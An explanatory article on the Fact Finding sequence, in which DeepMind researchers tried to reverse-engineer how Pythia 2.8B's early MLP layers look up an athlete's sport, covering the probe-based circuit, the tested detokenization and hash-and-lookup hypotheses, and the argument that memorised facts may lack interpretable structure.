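# The Fact Finding sequence: DeepMind's attempt to reverse-engineer factual recall in MLP layers

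## The task and the part of the model that looks up the sport

In *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of five posts, Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, János Kramár and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind tried to work out how a language model recalls facts. This is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers study a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to recover the algorithms it runs. They studied one narrow kind of fact, which sport an athlete plays, in Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters. They found the layers where the model looks up the sport from the athlete's name, but they could not explain how those layers do it and had essentially given up after six or seven person-months.

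### Tokens, layers and superposition

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Michael Jordan" is two tokens, and rarer names break into three or more. Each token enters the model as a vector, its embedding, which comes from a table with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. From there the model keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it:

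new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, a matrix (the unembedding) converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head gives each earlier position a weight, applies a fixed linear map (its OV matrix) to the vectors there, and adds the weighted result to the residual stream at the current position. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes the result through thousands of non-linear units called neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix. Every neuron therefore has its own input and output weights. A circuit is the set of components, and the connections between them, that carry out one task.

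Names are a good test of what MLP layers do because unrelated people can share a first name or surname. Adam Smith shares his first name with Adam Driver and his surname with Will Smith, so neither token alone identifies him. To recall a fact about him, the model has to combine the tokens into a representation of the person they name, a step researchers call detokenization. This step is a logical AND. For Michael Jordan, the first name must be Michael and the surname must be Jordan. A purely linear operation cannot compute an AND, so the model must use its MLP neurons at some point.

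It is harder to say how many neurons take part in processing each name. A model can represent more features (properties of the input, such as "plays basketball") than it has neurons or dimensions by spreading each feature over many of them, which is called superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported evidence of superposition in the early layers of real language models, using the compound "social security" as an example. There are far more word combinations to represent than a model has dimensions, and neurons that fire on many unrelated phrases make it possible to represent them. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.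 Single neurons may therefore be a better unit of analysis than most researchers thought in 2023.

Nanda and colleagues studied facts about athletes as a way to understand superposition. Almost all earlier circuit work had depended on finding a handful of important components and then tracing what feeds into them. That method works poorly when many neurons each contribute a little.

The team chose facts because they expected models to compress them heavily. A model benefits from storing as many facts as it can, and there are always more to store, whereas a small algorithm leaves nothing more to learn once the model has learned it. Facts of the same type can also share neurons with little interference, because a model never has to recall, for example, Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's sport on the same token. The team guessed that a model like GPT-3, which has 4.7 million neurons, stores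 more facts than it has neurons.

### What researchers already knew about factual recall

A rough account of how language models recall facts existed by 2023. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a method called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the embeddings of the subject, which made the right answer less likely. Then they restored the clean vector at one position and one layer at a time, to see which restorations made the right answer more likely again. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 on the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for only 1.6.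 Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model take in an encoding of the subject and output its remembered properties.

They also wrote new facts into the model by changing the weights of one MLP layer, but this is weaker evidence about where facts are stored than it seems. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* recounts that later researchers found they could change a fact by editing layers other than the ones where causal tracing locates it.

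Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information through GPT-2 and GPT-J by blocking attention between chosen positions. When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Their account has three steps:

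1. Early MLP layers enrich the subject's last token with many of its attributes.
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the final position.
3. Attention heads at the final position draw the matching attribute out of the enriched subject.

They observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions. They attributed a larger role to the lower MLP layers and the attention heads than Meng and colleagues did.

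The last step is often simple. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) approximated the path from the subject's vector s to the answer's vector o as o ≈ βWs + b, with a matrix W and a vector b for each relation and one scaling constant β for the whole model. They estimated W and b from eight examples and tested them on other subjects. In 48% of the 47 relations, the formula recovered the model's answer for a majority of subjects. It did badly on others, such as the chief executive of a company.

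None of these studies looked at the neurons of the early MLP layers, where the enrichment happens. The DeepMind team studied those neurons and presented its account of the circuit as a refinement of the earlier ones.

### The athletes and the prompts

The prompts were one-shot, meaning each included a worked example before the question. The first line was "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and the second was a line for the model to complete, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Golf is not one of the three sports studied (baseball, basketball and American football), so the example does not favour any of them. Without an example, the model did markedly worse and tended to continue with "his" or "her". The team guessed that the example raises the scores of all sports without changing the lookup itself. They used Pythia 2.8B because it was the smallest model that could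 do the task for many athletes.

The Google DeepMind team ran several thousand athletes' names from Wikidata through the model and kept the 1,500 for which it put more than 50% probability on the correct sport. The team acknowledges in its second post, which covers the circuit, that this may bias the sample. If the model had no information on a thousand of the athletes and picked one of three sports at random, about 333 of its guesses would be right and would look like recall. The 50% threshold, which the team applied over the whole vocabulary, removes many such cases because a guess tends to be unconfident, but it cannot remove a confident guess based on the sound of a name. The filter also means that the full model scores 100% on these athletes by construction. Every lower figure therefore measures how much of that performance survives a simplification of the model, not how many athletes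 Pythia gets right in general.

A second limit is that the sample holds 1,500 facts, while each of the five MLP layers at the centre of the study has about 10,000 neurons. The team acknowledged that this leaves the problem rather under-determined.

### Three steps from name to sport

The model's layers are numbered from 0 to 31. The circuit begins with attention heads in layers 0 and 1, which combine the tokens of the name at the position of its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then look up the athlete's sport by transforming the vector at that position until a linear map can read the sport from it. Finally, attention heads in the middle and later layers copy the sport from the name to the end of the prompt, where it raises the logit of the right answer.

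The researchers called the vector that the lookup produces a multi-token embedding. It forms on an entity's last token, and the entity's attributes can be read from it linearly. An ordinary embedding table provides this kind of vector for single tokens, but it has no entry for "Michael Jordan", so the early layers have to build one. The researchers thought it would hold his team and profession as well as his sport.

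The team worked out the steps in reverse, starting from the answer, because a reliable way to read the sport let them measure every step before it.

#### Reading the sport out

For each attention head and MLP layer, the team replaced the output at the prompt's final token with the output from a prompt about an athlete in another sport. The replacement affected only the direct path from that component to the logits. Only a few components had a real effect, including six attention heads. Those heads attend mostly to the last token of the name, and their output pushes the logits towards the right sport without further processing. The sport must therefore already be encoded at the name's tokens.

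The most important head was L16H20 (head 20 in layer 16). At the end of the prompt, it reads directly from the name, and at the name itself it writes an output that the other five heads use. Some of those five are specialised. L19H24 matters consistently only for baseball players, and L22H17 for basketball players and some baseball players.

Once its attention is fixed on the name, a head is a linear map, and so is the unembedding, so the team multiplied the OV matrix of L16H20 by the unembedding weights for " baseball", " basketball" and " football". The product is a linear probe with one direction for each sport. A linear probe is a classifier that reads a property from a model's internal vectors. Researchers usually train such probes on labelled examples. A probe built from the model's weights needs no training set, is harder to overfit, and can be interpreted in terms of the model's own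 parts.

The team then replaced all of the model's computation, starting from layer 16 on the name's last token, with the probe. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98%. They traced part of the loss to long names. The probe always reads the last token, but for some athletes L16H20 attends to an earlier one, perhaps because the first four tokens of a five-token name already identify the person.

To answer the prompt, the model has to produce a sport as well as choose among the three. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how the same model comes to produce a sport at all. They found heads that attend to the words "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many sports at once, whoever the athlete is. Other heads extract the sport from the name whatever the question, so "basketball" gets a boost even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". This fits the DeepMind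 account well, since it is what one would expect if the sport is represented at the name's position before the model has processed the question.

#### Isolating the lookup

Next the team applied the probe to the name's last token at earlier layers. It could read the sport with about 90% accuracy by layer 6, and accuracy had largely levelled off by around layer 8. Some later MLP layers (8, 11 and 13) still have a strong effect on the answer, which the team attributed to their boosting a signal already there. The team chose layer 6 as the boundary partly for convenience. Accuracy rose fairly continuously as they included more layers, with diminishing returns after about layer 5, and they wrote that they could have stopped almost anywhere from layer 4 to layer 15.

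Two further experiments stripped the lookup down. In one, the team gave the model only a start-of-text marker and the athlete's name, with no golf example and no question. The probe lost a little accuracy but still worked, so the model looks up the sport when it meets the name, whether or not anything has called for it. (How far back early layers look in ordinary text is a separate test, and its answer is less tidy.)

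In the other experiment they mean-ablated all attention from layer 2 onwards, replacing its outputs with their averages. This also had little effect on performance, but ablating attention in layer 0 or layer 1 severely damaged it. The model evidently combines the tokens of the name in the first two layers, and after that the processing at the last token depends very little on neighbouring tokens.

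With both simplifications, only a stack of MLP layers connects the gathered name to the sport, and each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The probe gave the correct sport for 85% of athletes after layer 6, and for 94% when the stack extended to layer 15.

#### Gathering the name

The team also checked whether the MLPs in the first two layers do any of the lookup. In Pythia, the attention and MLP of each layer work in parallel on the same input. MLP layer 0 therefore receives only the embedding of the current token and acts as a second embedding table. MLP layer 1 could do more, so the team mean-ablated it. Accuracy after layer 6 fell from 85% to 81%, and accuracy after layer 15 fell from 94% to 90%. According to Google DeepMind's third post, MLP layer 1 seems to help later heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete, but to matter little for identifying the sport.

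For athletes with two-token names, one more simplification was possible. The team froze the attention patterns in layers 0 and 1 at their averages, which lost little accuracy beyond the ablation of MLP layer 1. With the patterns frozen, gathering the name is nothing more than addition:

input to the lookup ≈ F(first name) + L(surname) + constant

L(surname) is the surname token's embedding plus its output from MLP layer 0. F(first name) contains the same two parts for the first name, which frozen attention heads move to the surname's position. The heads in layer 0 move the embedding, and those in layer 1 move both parts. Because F and L are different tables, "Duncan" gives a different vector as a first name than as a surname, and the sum of the two vectors for a full name preserves this distinction.

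A probe can recover little about the sport from the sum alone. When the team trained one directly on the sum, it reached about 50% accuracy on names it had not seen, against 33% for chance, and some of that margin probably comes from athletes with a token unique to them. The five MLP layers have to do the rest of the lookup. In this stripped-down network, which the team called the effective model, MLP layers 2 to 6 process the summed name and a probe then classifies the output as one of three sports. It classifies 86% of two-token names correctly.

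| Accuracy | Athletes | What the team had removed or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | All 1,500 | Everything from layer 16 onwards, replaced by the probe |
| About 90% | All 1,500 | Everything after layer 6, replaced by the probe |
| 85% (94% with MLP layers up to 15) | All 1,500 | As above, plus the text before the name and attention from layer 2 onwards |
| 81% (90% with MLP layers up to 15) | All 1,500 | As above, plus MLP layer 1 |
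| 86% | Two-token names only | As above, with attention patterns in layers 0 and 1 also frozen |

The last figure is higher than the one before it, even though the model has lost more, because the two figures are for different sets of athletes. The increase does not mean that freezing the attention helped.

### An outside test of the circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, later tested the circuit with their own software, AutoCircuit. They had to interpret the circuit a little because, according to the documentation of their version, *Sports players official*, the exact set of connections is somewhat ambiguous. Their version uses three-token names because they provide more data. They kept the connections inside the circuit and ablated all the others in two ways. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with an average,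 and resample ablation replaces it with the output for an athlete who plays a different sport.

Under resample ablation, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, below the 33% of random guessing, because everything outside the circuit was now supplying evidence for a wrong sport. This suggests that components outside the circuit also carry information about the sport, enough to outweigh the circuit when the two conflict. Miller and colleagues did not think the result negated the DeepMind hypothesis, because the DeepMind team was looking for where recall happens, not for every component that contributes to the answer. The accuracy figures in the table support the claim that MLP layers 2 to 6 can produce the sport from the name, but they do not show that the rest of the model contributes nothing.

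## What was tested inside the five MLP layers

MLP layers 2 to 6 receive a two-token name as the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, and the sport can be recovered from their output with a linear probe. In the third post of the series, Google DeepMind tried to explain the steps in between at the level of individual neurons. The team tested two possible mechanisms, single-step detokenization and "hash and lookup", and found that neither is right in its strict form.

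### Why the lookup needs non-linear neurons

If f is any linear function of the summed vectors, then

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

because both sides contain the same four name parts. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. Suppose a linear basketball detector gives each of them a score of 1 and fires at any score above 0.5. The scores of the false pairings, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, must then also add up to 2. At least one of them scores 1 or more, so the detector fires on a name that belongs to no basketball player it should recognise.

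A neuron can avoid this because it applies a non-linear activation function to its input. The simplest such function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Let is_michael be 1 when the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let is_jordan work the same way for the surname. Then

ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1)

is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. For Keith Smith the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron is therefore an AND gate. Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smoother function that is close enough to ReLU to do the same job reasonably well.

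Using one neuron for each athlete would be easy to interpret but would take many neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that each neuron can instead help detect many pairs of features. In its construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are present. To check for a particular pair, one averages the outputs of the neurons that read both of its features. Other features make some of those neurons fire too, but the error in the average stays small as long as few features are present at once.

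A set of m features has m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs. If the features are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons needed to detect every pair grows only as √m, ignoring logarithmic factors. The 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the same bound. These results hold for very large m, so they can't be used to calculate how many neurons a model like Pythia would need, but they make it plausible that a single MLP layer could look up a large number of names.

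### Single-step detokenization

The single-step hypothesis is a version of this idea for facts about people. Each neuron independently computes an AND on the raw name tokens and outputs every fact the model has stored about the athlete, and it does this for several athletes at once. A neuron that handles Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan in effect computes (Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan), so it also fires for Tim Jordan. When it fires for Michael Jordan, it also outputs Tim Duncan's facts. But each athlete has a different set of neurons, so the right facts add up across the set while the wrong ones largely cancel out.

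The "social security" example in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* works this way on a small scale. No single neuron responded only to that phrase, but the summed activations of three neurons in the same layer separated it almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

The hypothesis predicts that in Pythia 2.8B, the five MLP layers don't depend on one another, the same neurons matter for every fact about an athlete, and the neurons that write the sport compute the AND themselves.

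#### Cutting the paths between layers

The team mean-ablated the path between each pair of MLP layers but left intact the paths from those layers to the attention heads that extract the sport. Performance dropped significantly, especially for paths that start at MLP layer 2. The drop was clearer in the model's loss than in its accuracy, because loss rises whenever the right answer becomes less probable, while accuracy changes only when a wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one.

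When a reader suggested that the layers might all do the same computation in parallel, Nanda cited this result as evidence against the idea. The result is only weak evidence against the single-step hypothesis, though. MLP layer 2 might make a fixed change to the tokens, such as doubling the surname's vector, and later layers might depend on that change. Cutting the path would then do damage even if layer 2 played no real part in the lookup.

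#### Nine facts about Michael Jordan

The team next collected nine facts that the model could recall about Michael Jordan, including his sport, his shirt number, the year the NBA drafted him, the state where he went to college and the film he starred in (*Space Jam*). One neuron at a time, they replaced each neuron's activation on the token "Jordan" with its average over all 1,500 athletes and measured how the log probability of each right answer changed. For every pair of facts, they then calculated the correlation between the two sets of changes.

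These correlations were very low, which contradicts the prediction that the same neurons output everything about Jordan. Some neurons might still output a few of the facts together. The only moderate correlation was between his draft year (1984) and the year he played at the Olympics (1992), perhaps because both answers are years.

The test covers one athlete and only the first token of each answer. Removing a neuron can also give misleading results if other neurons compensate for it. But under the single-step hypothesis, the neurons act independently, so such compensation would itself be evidence against the hypothesis.

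#### Where the AND is computed

The last prediction needed a way to measure how far a neuron acts as an AND gate. The team used what it called the non-linear excess. With A for "the first name is Michael" and B for "the surname is Jordan", and E for the average activation over names of each kind, it is

E(A and B) − E(not A and B) − E(A and not B) + E(not A and not B)

The table shows this calculation for three invented neurons. The linear neuron has a base activation of 1. "Michael" adds 2 to it, and "Jordan" adds 3.

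| Neuron | Michael Jordan | Keith Jordan | Michael Smith | Keith Smith | Non-linear excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |

The team compared the excess before and after each neuron's GELU, because a neuron with a positive excess might only be passing on an AND that an earlier neuron computed. In the AND gate described earlier, the inputs to the activation function for the four names are 1, 0, 0 and −1, which give an excess of 0. The outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which give an excess of 1, so the neuron itself computes the AND. A neuron that only amplifies an existing AND has an excess of 1 both before and after the activation function, so the difference is 0.

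For each athlete, the researchers averaged over about 100 first names and 100 surnames, giving about 10,000 names that matched on neither token. They multiplied each neuron's increase in excess by its direct effect on L16H20, the attention head from which they had built the probe, then compared the sum with the whole non-linear excess in the probe's output. The median share was about 23%. Under the single-step hypothesis, it would be close to 100%. Most of the AND had therefore happened in earlier neurons, so the lookup has intermediate steps.

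The team was cautious about this measure because it was complicated and depended on choices such as counting only neurons whose excess increased and treating a negative excess before the GELU as zero. Other choices led to the same conclusion, and none brought the share close to 100%.

#### Single neurons in another model

Other models may rely more on individual neurons. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or thing. They found the best evidence in Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 200 popular entities, they picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently across prompts about that entity, and 99% of these neurons were in layers 0 to 5. For 131 of the 200 entities, reversing the sign of the neuron's activation impaired recall of that entity without destabilising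 the model.

They also replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the entity's neuron at that position. On questions the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among the model's top five next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron.

Neurons that give access to an entity's facts in general are much closer to the single-step picture than anything the DeepMind team found for Michael Jordan. But Yona and colleagues found weaker and less consistent effects in other model families, and they did not test Pythia. Many of their entities have one-word names, such as Paris and Tokyo, which leave the model little or nothing to combine. The Pythia result may therefore not hold for all models, but the Qwen result does not disprove it.

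### Hash and lookup

The DeepMind team's other hypothesis was that the intermediate steps serve to hash the name. The first few of the five layers would do the hashing, and the remaining layers would look up the hashed name and output the facts. In computing, a hash function turns each input into an output that looks random, so similar inputs end up with unrelated outputs. Here, hashing would make the vector for Michael Jordan nearly orthogonal to the vector for every other name, including Michael Smith and Tim Jordan.

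Hashing would help a neuron tell real basketball players from false pairings of their names. For example, if the vectors for Michael, Jordan, Tim and Duncan are orthogonal and of length 1, each full name can be represented as the sum of its two parts. A neuron whose input weights are the sum of the vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan then gives both players a score of 2, but it gives Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan the same score. If the early layers first turn each full name into its own orthogonal vector of length 1, a neuron whose weights are the sum of the two players' new vectors gives the players 1 and the false pairings 0.

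Different neurons could look up different facts, such as "plays basketball" and "plays for a team in Chicago", which would fit the low correlations for Michael Jordan. Hashing requires no knowledge of athletes, and a layer with random weights should do it fairly well. The strict hypothesis therefore predicts that the hashing layers process known and unknown names the same way and reveal nothing new about an athlete's sport.

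#### The evidence

To test this, the team trained a new probe on the residual stream after each layer, using 80% of the two-token names, and tested it on the other 20%. If the early layers only hashed, accuracy would be poor there and then jump suddenly. Instead, it rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The early layers must already be adding information about the sport, so the strict form of the hypothesis is false. The step suggests layer 5 is more specialised in lookup than the earlier layers.

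Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown names, which the team made by recombining the first names and surnames on its list. The difference appeared as early as MLP layer 1, which the team had removed from the effective model. This is weaker evidence than the probe result, because a model might hash frequent names more efficiently. It still rules out hashing that treats known and unknown names alike.

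A further experiment came out in favour of hashing. The team took two known names, such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and found the midpoint of an MLP layer's outputs for them. It did the same after swapping the surnames. For a linear layer the two midpoints would coincide, as the equation at the start of this section implies. The team divided the distance between them by the distance it obtained when it used arbitrary unknown names in place of the swapped ones:

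- A score of 0% means the layer preserves the linear structure completely.
- A score of 100% means Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan are no closer to the real players than random names are.

Most of the MLP layers scored 60% to 70%, and layer 2 scored slightly lower. The residual stream, which also retains the original sum, rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6.

Any non-linear layer will break linear structure to some extent, so the team repeated the experiment with the MLP weights and biases shuffled. The scores fell to between 20% and 40%, which suggests that training made the layers better at separating names that share a token. Starting from unknown names made no significant difference, as expected if the layers hash every name. But a layer full of AND gates would also break linear structure, so the result does not establish that hashing is these layers' main function.

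Sparse autoencoders often find features such as "the word 'the' in a mathematical text". Google DeepMind noted that an MLP layer may represent a combination like this even if the model does nothing with it. Proofs by Hänni and colleagues support this by showing that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of features linearly readable. Finding an AND in a layer therefore doesn't by itself show that the model learned to compute it.

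The researchers were left with a partial version of the hypothesis, in which the early layers mostly hash but also carry some information about the sport, which the later layers strengthen. Their evidence broadly fits this version, but many other results would too, because it sets no limit on how much of this information the early layers can carry.

### The baseball neuron

The best candidate for a lookup neuron was L5N6045 (neuron 6045 in layer 5), which fires more for baseball players than for other athletes. Its ROC AUC for detecting baseball players is 89.3%, meaning that it is more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen athlete from another sport 89.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

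The neuron also affects the answer through L16H20, raising the score for baseball and lowering the score for football. When the team mean-ablated the neuron, the full model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 85%, 75% and 57% for the right answer. This one neuron among tens of thousands evidently matters a good deal, but the model keeps most of its ability to recognise baseball players without it.

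The neuron partly amplifies a signal that earlier layers have already produced. Its input and output weights point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.456 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation). The input weights also have a cosine similarity of 0.22 with the direction that L16H20 converts into a higher score for baseball. But the neuron does more than amplify, because the AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83% after the team removed these directions and one for baseball relative to the other sports.

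The neuron also doesn't seem to represent baseball alone. In news articles it fired in baseball-like contexts and sometimes for other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia it also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping". A reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that "goal" might be a sign of "not American football", since goalkeepers play soccer. The team did not investigate further. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* similarly found that most neurons that seemed to detect one type of athlete responded to anything connected with the sport, and that the apparent hockey neuron seemed to be a Canada neuron.

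The team used neuron L5N6045 to test for lookup directly. A neuron that looks up individual players should respond to something specific to each one, whereas a neuron that only amplifies a "plays baseball" signal from earlier layers should respond to something the players share. The researchers took each athlete's residual stream vector and removed the part that lay in the span of the roughly 1,500 other athletes' vectors, which eliminated about 60% of the 2,560 dimensions. On the remainder, the neuron still had an AUC of about 60%, which at first looked like evidence that it used information unique to each athlete.

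They later realised that the projection might not remove everything the athletes share. Suppose every baseball player's vector consists of one common "plays baseball" direction plus a large amount of random noise. Because of the noise, the space spanned by the other players may not fully contain the common direction. Some of the shared signal then survives the projection, and the neuron can detect baseball players without looking up individual players. Either explanation would produce a result above chance, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

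### Few facts and many neurons

A more basic difficulty is that the five layers have more than 30 neurons for each athlete in the sample, so many different explanations of what those neurons do could fit the data.

The small sample also makes it hard to draw conclusions about superposition, which was the reason for the project. The layers have more neurons than the sample has athletes, so they could store these facts without superposition. Nanda and colleagues expected Pythia 2.8B to store more than 50,000 facts in total, which would make some sharing of neurons likely. But this inference relies on facts outside the sample, and the experiments did not measure how the athletes' sports share neurons with the model's other facts.

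The experiments provide more direct evidence that the computation is distributed, because the layers depend on one another and no single neuron accounts for the lookup. A distributed computation need not involve superposition, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* explains with the feature "is an athlete". If one neuron detects athletes poorly and several together detect them well, the neurons may be sharing many features in superposition, or each may cleanly detect one type of athlete.

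How distributed a computation appears also depends on the method used to analyse it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that circuits for subject–verb agreement were about 100 times smaller when they analysed neuron activations instead of the MLP layers' outputs. With a better method of estimating each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. They did not study athletes, and a grammatical rule may need far fewer neurons than a long list of names.

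The two hypotheses came largely from Nanda's intuitions about what the layers might be doing, and he acknowledged that there are many other possibilities. The five layers may use another mechanism that people could understand, or they may have no such mechanism.

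## Whether memorised facts leave any structure to interpret

In the fourth post of the series, Google DeepMind argued that the five MLP layers may contain no intermediate steps that people could understand, because recalling an athlete's sport is mostly memorisation. The argument is conceptual and starts from a definition of the task.

### The argument from memorisation

In a pure memorisation task, known examples do not help predict new ones, beyond providing base rates. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does not help anyone work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. In a generalisation task, a rule learned from known examples also works for new ones. The team illustrated the difference with two sets of red and blue points. In one set, the team assigned the colours at random, so a network can only memorise the colour of each point. In the other, the points form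 nine clusters in a checkerboard pattern, so a network that detects which cluster a point belongs to also gets the colours of new points right.

A microfeature is a property specific to one example or a few, such as "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature is a property that many examples share, such as "is in the top-left cluster". Macrofeatures can be irrelevant to a task: many athletes have the first name George, but this reveals very little about their sport. With these terms, the argument has three steps:

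1. A pure memorisation task has no relevant macrofeatures. If it had any, a model could use them to make good guesses about new examples, and the task would not be pure memorisation.
2. The model's intermediate states can therefore represent only irrelevant macrofeatures or mixtures of microfeatures.
3. A circuit explanation needs intermediate steps that mean something in terms of the task. Since there are none, the only complete explanation is the table of inputs and outputs.

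"Plays basketball" is a relevant macrofeature, but the team excluded it because it is the answer, which the model does not have until it finishes the lookup. In Pythia 2.8B, however, the sport becomes easier to read with each of the five layers, so the later layers receive a partial answer, and neuron L5N6045 partly amplifies it. "Probably baseball" is a meaningful intermediate state, but it does not explain how the first evidence for baseball arose.

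### A neuron as a lookup table

The second step is easiest to see with a single neuron. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on LeBron James, 1 on Aaron Judge and some other number on each remaining athlete. On this list of athletes, the neuron is exactly equal to

3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + …

which is a lookup table with one entry per athlete. A layer's output is a weighted sum of such tables and so is also a table. The invented numbers below show how four neurons could separate two basketball players from two baseball players. Each entry is the neuron's contribution to the score for basketball.

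| | LeBron James | Donovan Mitchell | Aaron Judge | Babe Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron B | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Neuron C | 0 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Neuron D | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The totals are positive for the basketball players and negative for the baseball players, but every neuron responds to players of both sports. Neuron A cannot be described more briefly than by listing the values in its row. The team regards training as solving a constraint satisfaction problem by finding weights that give each total the correct sign.

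Any network, including one that classifies the 70,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, can be read as a lookup table on a finite list of inputs. But a neuron in an image classifier may also have a shorter description, such as "there is a vertical edge on the left". Google DeepMind argued that in pure memorisation the table is the only description.

### Is there nothing left to explain?

The third step is weaker than the first two. A network with one neuron for each athlete would only memorise, yet it would be easy to read, and anyone who wanted to erase an athlete would know which neuron to remove. The team would count this as writing out the table, but this table is much more useful than the one above. The definition of the task therefore doesn't settle how readable a network will be. The argument also needs the team's claim, made in the first post, that one neuron per entity would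 be very inefficient and that training doesn't strongly favour a readable layout over the many dense ones that also work. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what training does, so experiments have to test it.

In one simple case, memorisation left a visible pattern. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) trained small networks to compress inputs with 10,000 features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. With few training examples, the features were scattered messily in the two-dimensional space, but the examples sat at the corners of a regular polygon. With many examples, the network instead arranged five of the general features in a pentagon. The paper calls the memorised examples "single data point features", which are microfeatures. The intermediate states had no general meaning, which is consistent with DeepMind's argument,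 but their arrangement followed a simple rule. The setup made a regular pattern more likely, because the examples were nearly orthogonal and the researchers had scaled them to equal length. The networks also had to reproduce their input, whereas a model recalling an athlete's sport has to produce a nearly arbitrary label.

The DeepMind team tested arbitrary labels by training networks of one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to random binary labels. Unlike in the Pythia study, the researchers knew all the data and could generate as much as they liked. According to the first post, the toy networks were no easier to interpret, and the team found neither internal sparsity nor meaningful intermediate states. The fourth post, which grew out of this work, does not report the experiments. When a reader asked about them, the team explained privately that it had run several and left them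 out because the results were all negative. The results support the argument, but without the details others can't tell how hard the team looked or which methods it tried.

### Other kinds of explanation

Google DeepMind left open the possibility of explaining a lookup without circuits. One alternative is to describe how the computation is organised without giving each part a meaning. The network might resemble a model made by bagging, which combines many weak classifiers trained on different samples of the data, with each neuron acting as one classifier. If 101 classifiers each choose correctly between two sports 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time.

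The team saw two problems with this approach. When an experiment refutes one such hypothesis, several similar ones remain, often harder to refute. It is also unclear how knowing that a lookup resembles bagging would help if the individual votes still mean nothing.

The other alternative is to look for the cause of a model's answer in its training data. Influence functions estimate how much each training example affects a given output. The result is trivial for a network trained only to memorise a list, because the list already shows where each answer came from. But it could be informative for a language model, which learns facts as a by-product of predicting text.

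The training examples that influence a model's recall of a fact may also be surprising. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced a method called TrackStar and applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters. TrackStar found influential examples better than earlier methods that also rely on the model's gradients. But BM25, a standard text-search method that does not use the model, was better at finding passages that state the fact. Part of the gap may be a shortcoming of TrackStar, and part arises because passages that do not state a fact can still influence its recall. Influential passages and passages that state the fact overlapped more in better models, so explaining recall by tracing it to training examples may become more useful as models improve.

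A third approach looks for statistical traces of memorisation in the weights. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) examined how sharply a model's loss changes as its weights move in different directions. Each memorised example produces sharp curvature in a different direction, so when curvature is averaged over many examples, the directions used for memorisation are flatter than those used for general rules. Factual recall relied on these flatter directions, and removing them made it worse. This is a kind of structure, and it may help separate stored facts from general skills, but it does not explain how the model gets from an athlete's name to their sport.

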